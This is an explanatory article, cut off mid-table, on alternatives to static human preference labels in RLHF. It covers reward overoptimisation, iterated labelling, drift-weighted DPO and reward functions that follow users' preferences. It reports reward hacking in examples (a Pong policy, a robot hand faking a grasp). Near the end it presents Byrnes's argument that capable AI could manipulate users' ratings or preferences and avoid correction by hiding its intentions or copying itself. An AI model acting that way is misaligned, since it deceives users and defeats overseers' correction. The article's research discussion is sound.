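# Dynamic reward models and self-supervised learning as alternatives to static human preference labels

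## What are static preference labels, and why look beyond them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. Each recorded choice is a preference label. A reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, learns to predict these labels, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. The labels are static when developers collect them and fit the reward model to them only once, and change neither while the language model trains.

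Researchers have proposed two broad ways to address problems with fixed human preference labels. A dynamic reward model changes as the language model changes, either during training or between training rounds. A self-supervised signal computes the reward from unlabelled data or the model's own outputs, so it doesn't need a human label for each example.

### From a comparison to an update

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that most later work builds on. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers to get a starting model. For a second set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine sampled answers per prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise labels, though they are heavily correlated.

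A single preference label contains little information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to several language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source, and the user preferred that answer. The label doesn't show whether the user chose it for its accuracy, caution or length.

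To get from choices to scores, reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depend only on the gap between their scores, r₁ and r₂:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the two answers score 1.2 and 0.2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers the first. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 73%, because only the difference between scores matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each label adds the negative logarithm of its probability to the loss. In this example, a label for the first answer adds 0.31 and a label for the second adds 1.31, so surprising labels move the scores more.

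Reinforcement learning calls the model in training a policy: a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Training the policy on the score alone tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation and some answers score well for bad reasons. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

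Here x is the prompt, y the policy's answer, and the reference a frozen copy of the starting model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in nats, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy gives an answer 20 times its reference probability, the penalty on that answer is β times log 20, or about 3β. The exact solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A one-point lead in score therefore multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

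*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is now a common way to turn rewards into policy updates. The policy samples a group of answers to one prompt (64 in that paper), and each answer gets a reward. The algorithm computes a weight for each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Answers with positive weights become more probable and those with negative weights less so, with a limit on the size of each step and a KL term against the reference model. For example, if four answers have rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the weights are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, every weight is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the prompt contributes nothing to the update beyond the KL term. GRPO only needs a reward that separates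 the answers within a group, so anything that ranks a model's own samples can replace the reward model, even a count of how many other samples agree.

### What happens when training pushes a fixed reward model too hard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran an influential experiment on this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted, so they replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the true quality of the answers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always favouring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the small models, both by reinforcement learning and by drawing n answers and keeping the one the small model scored highest,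 and tracked the gold score throughout.

The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, and that last stage is what the authors call overoptimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted two curves:

- best of n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). Roughly, α sets how fast quality climbs at first, and β sets how steeply it later declines. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. The curve was chosen using runs of up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it still held up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats).

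The gold score declined more slowly with larger reward models. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would, but didn't improve the gold score at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

They attribute most of the decline to distribution shift, a difference between the answers the reward model learned from and those it now has to score. In their example, the longer answer happens to be better in every labelled pair, so the reward model learns that length is good, and training then pushes the policy to write longer answers than any in the labelled data.

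The experiment used GPT-3-era models, and it doesn't include human labelling errors because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition. Even so, the shape of the curve has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

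Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They studied how the peak depends on the number of labels, which Gao and colleagues had left open. The peak grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. On that curve, repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fits their smallest reward model almost as well, and even on that curve the same gain would take 150 million.

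In their theoretical model, returns diminish because a set of M comparisons touches at most 2M answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of N random answers beats the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of log N, so each extra batch would add little even with perfect knowledge of the labelled answers. The same argument limits how far the policy should move, because the labels don't support movement beyond a KL divergence of roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted sampled answers, without involving people or training a policy. Their proof also assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing yet about the quality of the answers, so it doesn't cover choosing new pairs during training, which a dynamic reward model tries to take advantage of.

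### Four complaints

Critics of fixed labels tend to run several complaints together, although the remedies differ.

One problem with static labels is that they describe answers from an older policy. Most of the comparisons used to train Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT were of answers from the starting model, and only some were from later versions, so the reward model learned mostly from answers written before further training changed the model. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert recommends on-policy labels, meaning labels on answers from the current family of models, but he admits that the need for them "is not well documented". *DeepSeekMath* gives the same concern as its reason for retraining the reward model on the policy's recent answers, with 10% older data mixed in.

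The most concrete complaint about human preference labels is their cost. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, delivered over about six weeks, and expects buyers to discard much of the early batches. Those prices look worse given the slow curve that Aouad and colleagues found. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) add in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that labels are even more expensive in expert fields, which is plausible, though they do not measure it.

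Human judges also make mistakes, especially on work they cannot properly assess. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Disagreement alone is probably not the main danger. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that reversed about a third of their labels, the peak still followed much the same slow curve, because random errors tend to average out. Errors that labellers share do not average out, and Lambert lists several, including a preference for long answers and for flattery. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that if the same labellers supply the training data and grade the result, good grades show little more than that the model has fitted those labellers.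 Yang and colleagues argue that judges may need a model's help to find mistakes at all in work at or beyond expert level.

Preferences also change. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert says they drift both during and after labelling. He offers no measurements, and of the four complaints, this one has the least evidence here. The PRISM example shows a closely related problem. "Jacob Zuma" was the right answer until early 2018, and a label from 2017 that favoured it would still favour it today.

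| Complaint | Dynamic reward model | Self-supervised signal |
|---|---|---|
| Labels describe an older policy | Helps, if each update brings in evidence about current answers | Scores current answers by construction, with no guarantee that the scores are right |
| Labels are scarce and costly | Costs more if updates use new human labels; helps only if they use something else | Helps; this is its main attraction |
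| Judges err on hard work | No help if the same judges label again | Swaps the judges' errors for the model's own, unless an outside check settles the answer |
| Preferences change | Helps, given fresh evidence of what people want | No help on its own, since no news of people's wishes reaches the training |

A developer who can't afford more labels therefore needs a different method from one whose users' preferences have changed. Human judges' errors are hard to fix with either dynamic reward models or self-supervised learning. Updating a reward model more often doesn't correct a bias that every new label repeats, and replacing the judges helps only if the replacement is more reliable on the questions they got wrong.

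### The case for leaving the labels alone

With a fixed set of labels, researchers can see who judged what and under which instructions, count the disagreements, and refit the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did a check of this kind, which required stored labels linked to individual labellers. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen group and 72.4% on the people whose labels were used in training, so the models had learned something broader than the habits of particular contractors.

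Fixed rewards also make experiments comparable. If two training methods use the same frozen reward model, a difference in their results probably comes from the methods. If each method's reward model changes during training, one run may end with a higher reward only because its reward model scores more leniently.

The strongest argument, though, concerns drift. A policy can exploit a frozen reward model but cannot alter it. Developers can later rerun that model on the final answers and have people review those with suspiciously high scores. Once the reward depends on the policy's own outputs, the policy influences its own grading. Yang and colleagues list "feedback drift" among the risks of more autonomous rewards, in which policies and evaluators adapt to each other while performance on independent criteria stalls or declines.

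In practice, for the most part, only the company that holds the labels can audit them. Lambert reports that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. OpenAI published its instructions to the InstructGPT labellers but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy. He describes the link from written specification to data to behaviour as largely unaudited.

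Although fixed labels "cannot drift," the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current answers changes, and the 2022 curve shows it falling. The best argument for fixed labels seems to be that some can be kept out of training and used for evaluation, whatever the training itself uses.

### Where the human input goes

"No labels during training" is an easy phrase to misread. Yang and colleagues offer a five-level ladder that sorts methods by what people still have to supply as learning goes on:

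- L0: a person provides an answer, a preference or a judgement for every training example.
- L1: people's criteria go into a reusable evaluator, such as a reward model, a written rubric or a language model acting as judge, which can then score any number of answers.
- L2: the reward comes from the model's confidence, from agreement among its samples, from a stored reference or from an observable outcome such as a program passing its tests. The tasks still come mostly from outside.
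- L3: the system generates or selects its own tasks, while people set broad goals, constraints and starting conditions.
- L4: rewards, tasks and policy develop together, and people concentrate on intent, safety constraints and independent oversight. The authors present this level as an ideal.

Ordinary RLHF spans L0 and L1. In the last stage of InstructGPT's training, the policy trained on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, but every update still depended on the contractors' preferences through the reward model. Yang and colleagues put training on mathematics problems with an answer key at L0, even though a program does the marking, because somebody had to supply an answer for each problem. A reward based on majority vote removes the need for an answer key but still requires the questions.

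A method's place on the ladder doesn't depend on whether its reward model is static or dynamic. A reward model that developers refit every week on new human labels occupies the same rungs as one they froze a year ago, though it uses more human labour. Yang and colleagues say that the levels do not measure reliability or alignment, and they link each way of removing people to a typical error: rewards from confidence or agreement can reinforce mistakes that all of a model's samples share, and rewards from tests can favour a program that behaves wrongly in cases the tests don't cover.

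## Does it help to collect fresh human labels during training?

The most direct way to keep a reward model current is to pause training now and then, ask people to compare the policy's latest answers, and refit the reward model with the new labels. Most evidence suggests this helps, although few experiments separate the benefit of fresher labels from the benefit of more labels.

### From video clips to weekly batches

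Researchers were updating reward models during training well before chatbots made RLHF famous. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught simulated robots to move and programs to play Atari games by showing people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which showed better behaviour. While the policy acted and learned from the current reward model, the software sent people pairs of clips from that behaviour, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. Labels came fastest at the start, and the rate roughly halved each time the number of training steps doubled.

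Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the beginning, with poor results. The policy soon behaved in ways that the early clips hadn't covered, so the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. For this comparison, a program supplied the labels from the true game score, so human error can't explain the difference.

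The human labour was cheap. People needed three to five seconds per comparison, and the team estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Labels for language models cost more because reading two long answers takes far more time than watching two short clips.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic retrained their reward models and language model policies roughly weekly for about five weeks. Crowdworkers supplied 22,000 comparisons of the new policies' answers, and each time the team retrained, they mixed the new comparisons with the old ones. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so the team showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

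Crowdworkers preferred the models this process produced, but those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test of two runs with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One run used only comparisons of answers from the starting model. The other took a third of its comparisons from that model, a third from answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several (usually 16), and a third from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data.

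That result rules out the size of the dataset as the explanation, but some of the gain may come from the best-of-16 answers rather than the weekly updates. Bai and colleagues thought the quality of their crowdworkers had probably improved as the project went on, so better labels may also explain part of the gain.

Meta used the same approach on a much larger scale for *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and recorded how much better their choice was. Meta collected new comparisons every week, more than 1.4 million in all, and trained five successive chat models as the data came in. It kept collecting labels to limit distribution shift. The paper doesn't report a run with fixed labels for comparison, so it is better evidence that a large developer found the practice worth paying for than of how much the practice improved the models.

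Up to the third version, Meta trained each model only on the best answers from the previous version, and the third was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

### What to keep between rounds

Meta's trouble with rhymes is an example of a choice that every developer who repeats RLHF has to make. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, break each round into these steps:

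1. The latest policy writes two answers to each prompt.
2. Judges record which answer they prefer.
3. Developers choose which labels to train on: only the new ones, all the labels so far, or a sample from every round.
4. They fit a new reward model to those labels, starting from the same checkpoint each time.
5. They use the new reward model alone or combine it with earlier ones.
6. They choose where the policy restarts: from the original fine-tuned model, from the latest policy, or from somewhere in between.
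7. They train the policy against the reward and begin the next round.

Wolf and colleagues compared the options in steps 3, 5 and 6 using the same kind of simulation as Gao and colleagues. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the reward models 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. The team ran four rounds, each adding labels for 1,000 instructions, and repeated every set-up with eight random seeds, except one that had four.

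Pooling all the labels worked best, especially when the policy had moved between 50 and 200 nats from its starting point. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy collapsed and its gold score became negative. The gold scores of fourth-round policies stayed positive at those distances, whichever labels the reward model was trained on. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), which let the policies move further than a developer who wanted a usable model would probably allow.

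The runs that used only the newest labels are the most informative about freshness, because their last reward model had the same number of labels as the first. The policy trained against the last one still held up much better, so fresh labels seem to help even when the number of labels stays the same. Pooling labels across rounds also helps, because by the fourth round the reward model has four times as much data.

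Wolf and colleagues didn't test collecting all 4,000 labels at once on the original policy's answers, so it's hard to say how much better four rounds are than one large batch. The first round may also have been an unusually weak baseline, because its reward model had only 1,000 labels, about half of what Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. The models and data differ, so the threshold may too, but a developer who starts with 100,000 labels would probably see a smaller improvement from the second round.

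Combining reward models made less difference. With the 70-million-parameter models, neither averaging the reward models' scores nor averaging their weights clearly beat using the newest reward model alone. With the larger models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did almost as well as pooling the labels by the fourth round. Both methods require every reward model to score every answer, which adds computation to policy training.

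Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model each round, as Bai and colleagues had done, was the most reliable option. When the policy instead continued from the previous round, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. A better reward model didn't fix this, apparently because long training had left the policy's answers with too little variety to learn from.

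Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final policies. Performance improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly didn't recover. Restarting also discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds and limits how far training can go.

Gains flattened after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The reward model's average scores came closer to the gold model's each round, but the scores still diverged at high KL distances. New labels make the reward model accurate for answers like those the last policy gave, but the next policy can then produce different ones.

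### Getting more from each new label

At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) have since made the comparison by label budget that Wolf and colleagues left out. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, they trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in four ways. The offline version used only labels on the starting policy's answers. The periodic version retrained everything from scratch every 25,600 labels. The online version updated both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 labels. The fourth version also updated continuously, but selected which answers to compare.

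For each prompt in the online version, the policy generated 16 answers and the judge compared two chosen at random. The fourth version used a reward model with several scoring heads and chose the pair based on how much the heads disagreed, which is a measure of uncertainty. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the offline version trained on 200,000.

Earlier online methods, which updated continuously, improved for a while and then got sharply worse. In these experiments, the policy update multiplies each answer's contribution by p − ½, where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the answer beats its rival. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to this factor, so that an answer with an even chance of winning also becomes slightly more probable. This eliminated the sharp decline without their having to slow training.

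The tenfold saving comes from several changes, including the constant and the choice of pairs, so it doesn't measure the effect of fresher labels alone. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion offline ones, but they had only 200,000 training prompts and extrapolated the curves well past their data. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the preference labels and also graded the results.

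Even so, the result suggests that developers may avoid the slow returns Aouad and colleagues found by choosing the pairs during training, which their proof doesn't cover. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats that choice as a budgeting problem. Extra answers are cheap to generate and human labels are expensive, so a developer can generate many answers and pay people to compare only the pairs that should most improve the final policy.

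Choosing which pairs to label isn't easy. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare the clips on which several reward models disagreed most, and on some tasks this did worse than picking clips at random. Reward models can disagree about a pair because a label would be informative, but also because the clips are strange or about equally good.

### Reusing the old labels

A developer who can't buy new labels can try to make the old ones more relevant. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this by giving more weight to labelled pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. For a pair of answers a and b, the weight is

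w = [π_now(a) × π_now(b)] / [π_old(a) × π_old(b)]

where π_now and π_old are the probabilities that the current and original policies give each answer. If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write a, and half as likely to write b, the pair's weight is 1.5. With enough data, a reward model trained with these weights becomes as accurate on the current policy's answers as its design allows, and nobody has to label anything new.

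The weights are hard to use in practice. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (words or parts of words), so the ratios for long answers can be enormous or tiny, and a handful of pairs would dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001. That turns a weight of one million into 1.014, so most pairs count almost equally.

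The reported gains on summarization are nevertheless large. The team retrained the reward model between stages of policy training and used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate rose from 62.9% under standard training to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and a single seed, it rose from 64.9% to 79.8%. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about three or four points.

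Much of the improvement probably comes from a change to the KL penalty rather than from the reweighting. At each new stage, the method measures the penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which leaves the policy freer to move. When Ackermann and colleagues made only that change and kept the original reward model, the win rate rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. The complete method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The reweighted reward model therefore seems to add one to four points, but this test used only one seed, and results in the main experiment varied by two or three points between seeds. A looser penalty doesn't fully explain the gain, because weakening the ordinary KL penalty didn't work as well as the complete method.

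The method requires the probability of each labelled answer under the policy that wrote it, which rules out many public datasets that mix answers from different models. Also, if the policy has started writing a kind of answer that nobody ever labelled, the reward model can't learn whether people like it from the old pairs, however they are weighted.

Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, select old labels instead of weighting them. They pause training, have the policy answer the prompts in a stored preference dataset, and measure how closely its answers resemble the stored ones. They then refit the reward model on the 2,000 closest of about 75,000 records and resume training. They reason that a label is more informative when one of its answers resembles what the policy would write now, whether people preferred or rejected that answer.

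The experiment tested four ways of choosing the records. After two rounds, all four beat a policy whose reward model was trained on 2,000 ordinary records, with win rates of 53% to 59%. Against a policy whose reward model was trained on all 75,000, two of the four won 55% of comparisons and the other two won 41%. Selecting for similarity to preferred answers did best in the first comparison but lost in the second, so it isn't clear which rule a developer should use. The experiment used GPT-2 Medium, a very small model by current standards, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The results are reasonable evidence that a few relevant labels can replace many irrelevant ones, but weak evidence about larger models.

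### Do developers still buy fresh comparisons?

AI developers do collect fresh human labels during training, but it's hard to find out how many, or how often. Lambert describes a market, as of 2026, in which vendors deliver comparisons in weekly batches. Buyers who want labels for mathematics or code have to book them weeks ahead. If a team then finds that its policy isn't ready, it often can't postpone the work, and may pay people to compare answers from a model it no longer trusts.

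Lambert also says that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Many teams new to RLHF skip human comparisons and use AI labels or ready-made reward models. He writes that, apart from comparisons, developers now mainly pay people to write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

Researchers still collect human comparisons when the judgement is unusual or difficult. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators read pairs of long research reports side by side, chose one from each pair, and wrote down their main reason. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), two to six people per prompt compared two answers from an AI agent and marked whether each leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed. In both projects people labelled a fixed set of answers, so they're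 evidence that human judgement is still worth collecting, but they don't show that anyone collects fresh labels during training.

### What new labels don't fix

Fresh comparisons become less useful as the policy improves, because good answers are harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between the starting model's answers, 70% for best-of-16 answers, and 67% for answers from the weekly policies. *Llama 2*'s helpfulness reward model picked the answer annotators preferred 80.7% of the time when they had called it significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they saw almost no difference, where guessing would get 50%.

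The amount of labelling work, meanwhile, doesn't fall. If each of Meta's 1.4 million comparisons took two minutes, which is only a guess, the labelling would have taken about 47,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work for one person. Choosing pairs carefully could reduce that a lot, but people would still have to read the answers in each pair.

Repeated labelling also lets the policy influence its own future reward, since it writes the answers from which the reward model learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what a policy would maximise if it took this influence into account:

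effective reward = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

Here r(x, y) is the current score of answer y to prompt x, I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's parameters if y appeared slightly more often in its training data, and g is the direction of parameter change that raises the policy's average score. If the reward model overrates y but the judges don't, retraining on y will lower its score and usually the scores of similar answers. The second term is then negative, and a policy that accounted for retraining would avoid y. Ordinary training leaves this term out, so the policy keeps exploiting y until the reward model is next retrained.

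Whether the refit repairs the damage depends partly on the reward model. In Gauthier and colleagues' small experiments, the process was most likely to go wrong when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Training on exploitative answers could then reinforce the error. They propose a penalty that approximates the missing term, and report better answers than standard iterated training with Llama-3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that collapse is not inevitable, since their pooled reward models became more accurate every round.

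A bias in the labels is harder to deal with. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies an unwanted trait that appears more often in preferred answers, so that training amplifies it. The researchers sampled new answers from their best policy, had GPT-4.1 rank them, added these labels to the old ones and retrained. In the early rounds, the trait spread to almost every answer. Later rounds suppressed it, but overall quality improved less. This happened without the judge getting better at detecting the trait, because by then nearly all the new pairs compared two biased answers. The new labels therefore didn't train the reward model to favour the trait, and they diluted the old labels that did.

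People have blind spots too, and new labels would repeat them. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time and often preferred answers containing broken web links, despite instructions to reward honesty. An expert could need hours to find a subtle error in a proof or a long program, compared with a few seconds to check a link.

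## Should the reward follow users' changing preferences?

Wolf and colleagues retrained their reward models every round, but the gold model that stood in for human judges never changed, so each new reward model estimated the same target. Real users can change their minds, which changes the target. When developers retrain on fresh labels and a new label contradicts an old one, they can't easily tell whether the old reward model was wrong or people now want something different.

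Whether the reward should follow a change in users' preferences depends mostly on what caused the change, which preference labels don't show. An assistant that sticks to people's old preferences serves them badly if they have since learned something new. But if the assistant itself changed what they want, following the new preferences rewards it for doing so.

### Giving old labels less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, deal with changes that don't come from the AI, such as new information, social trends, or a different mix of people answering the questions. Their method adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO uses the policy's own probabilities as scores:

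r(x, y) = τ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The full formula has another term, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out in comparisons. An answer's score is positive if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model. DPO fits these scores to the labels with the Bradley–Terry formula, just as ordinary RLHF fits a reward model.

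Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) multiplies each label's contribution to the loss by a weight that depends on its age:

weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

T is the current time step, t is the step at which someone gave the label, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest labels, from step T − 1, have a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, which Son and colleagues used in two of their three language-model experiments, labels ten steps older have a weight of 0.60, and labels 50 steps older have a weight of 0.08. If 100 steps contain equal numbers of labels, their total weight is only about that of 20 steps at full weight, so favoring recent preferences reduces the effective size of the dataset.

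For a simplified policy, Son and colleagues derive a suitable value of γ:

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

B is an upper limit on how far the true preferences move in total, and d is the number of parameters that describe them. The more preferences drift, the lower γ should be. With γ set by this formula, the upper bound on the gap between the trained policy and the best policy for present preferences shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. Standard results for fixed preferences give a square root, so halving the bound takes only four times as many. The formula also requires the developer to know B in advance, which seems unrealistic for a chatbot's users.

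Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama-2-7B with simulated drift. In one experiment, they gradually moved the answers to survey questions from typical American ones to typical German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO predicted the latest preferences with more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for DPO. In two other experiments, they switched reward models partway through the data. NS-DPO led by up to about 20 percentage points when most preferences had reversed shortly before the end, and the two methods did equally well when no preferences had changed.

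These results support the idea, but the drift was extreme. When labels switched from one general-purpose reward model to another, NS-DPO had no advantage unless the two models disagreed on more than about 70% of pairs. It's hard to imagine a chatbot's users reversing that many of their preferences. In the experiment that switched from helpfulness to safety, the team used the date of the switch to set γ, which a developer wouldn't normally know. The exact value of γ may not matter much, since final accuracy in a smaller synthetic test was stable for γ between 0.5 and 0.9.

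A single γ also discounts every label at the same rate, even though a label about who is president may become less useful over ten years and a label that marks a correct sum as better than an incorrect one will not. And the method assumes that the latest preference is the right one to follow.

### Rewarding consequences instead of opinions

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want rewards to depend less on people's opinions of answers. They call preference labels "human prejudgement" because an expert rates advice before anyone has seen the result of following it. A policy trained on these labels can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate.

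One proposal is to use "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor or carbon dioxide levels for a system that works on climate change. Human reports can be grounded too, as long as they come after the event. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was good, while an expert who has only read the recipe has to guess.

Since no single measurement covers everything a user might want, the reward has to adapt:

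1. The user states a goal, such as getting fitter.
2. A neural network combines relevant measurements, such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken, into a score.
3. The AI system learns to raise that score, without a human label for each action.
4. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts how the network combines the measurements.

Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels. The AI system optimises the measurements, while the reward function changes to improve the user's satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning. The same mechanism would correct a reward that measures the user's goal badly and update it when the goal changes. For example, the reward could change because step counts turned out to be a poor measure of fitness, or because the user had decided to train for strength instead.

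Proponents of letting the reward follow users' changing preferences argue that it makes mistakes easier to correct. For example, if a system told to make paperclips started to worry people, their concern would change its reward before the system used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The proposal is a sketch, with no experiments to support it.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement-learning systems, argues that the plan would fail. An AI system rewarded for the steps a fitness tracker records could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the system could pressure the user into giving good ratings, or change the user into someone who gives them. In Byrnes's view, adjusting the mix of measurements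 doesn't help if every available mix rewards something dangerous when a capable system pursues it hard enough.

Silver and Sutton could answer that people will notice and adjust the reward again. Byrnes agrees that this works today and expects it to keep working for a while. When an AI system misbehaves, its developers switch it off, change the reward and retrain it. He expects this to fail once a system can plan well enough to avoid correction, for instance by hiding its intentions or copying itself elsewhere. Limiting the reward to short-term results might reduce the danger, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

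In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe will take an enormous amount of research. He still thinks a system that responds to people's distress could be safer than one with a fixed goal. A reader commenting on Byrnes's post suggests that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems, which would give them tools for alignment too. Byrnes expects companies to train flagrant lying and cheating out of current kinds of models, but says that he, like Silver and Sutton, is writing about future systems that depend far more on reinforcement learning. Another reader expects patches to hold in every case that developers test and then fail in more extreme ones.

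Whether the reward should follow users' changing preferences depends mainly on whether users can correct it before the AI system learns to influence their corrections. Byrnes's most alarming predictions concern systems that don't exist yet, so experiments on current models can't settle them. His narrower claim, that rewarding satisfaction can also reward manipulation, is easier to examine.

### When the AI can change what people want

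*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. NS-DPO would give the later request more weight, although Alice made the earlier one to guard against requests like it.

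Standard reinforcement learning assumes one reward function that scores every action. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and let the AI's actions change that state. The same action can then get different scores from the same person at different times, so someone has to decide which scores the AI should maximise.

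In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or leave him alone. Bob initially hates the idea and scores an exposure at −100. After one exposure he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each later exposure at +100. Suppose for simplicity that the system acts three times, and that leaving Bob alone scores 0 while he is in his original state of mind.

| Which preferences count | Show Bob conspiracy theories three times | Leave Bob alone |
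|---|---|---|
| Those he had at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
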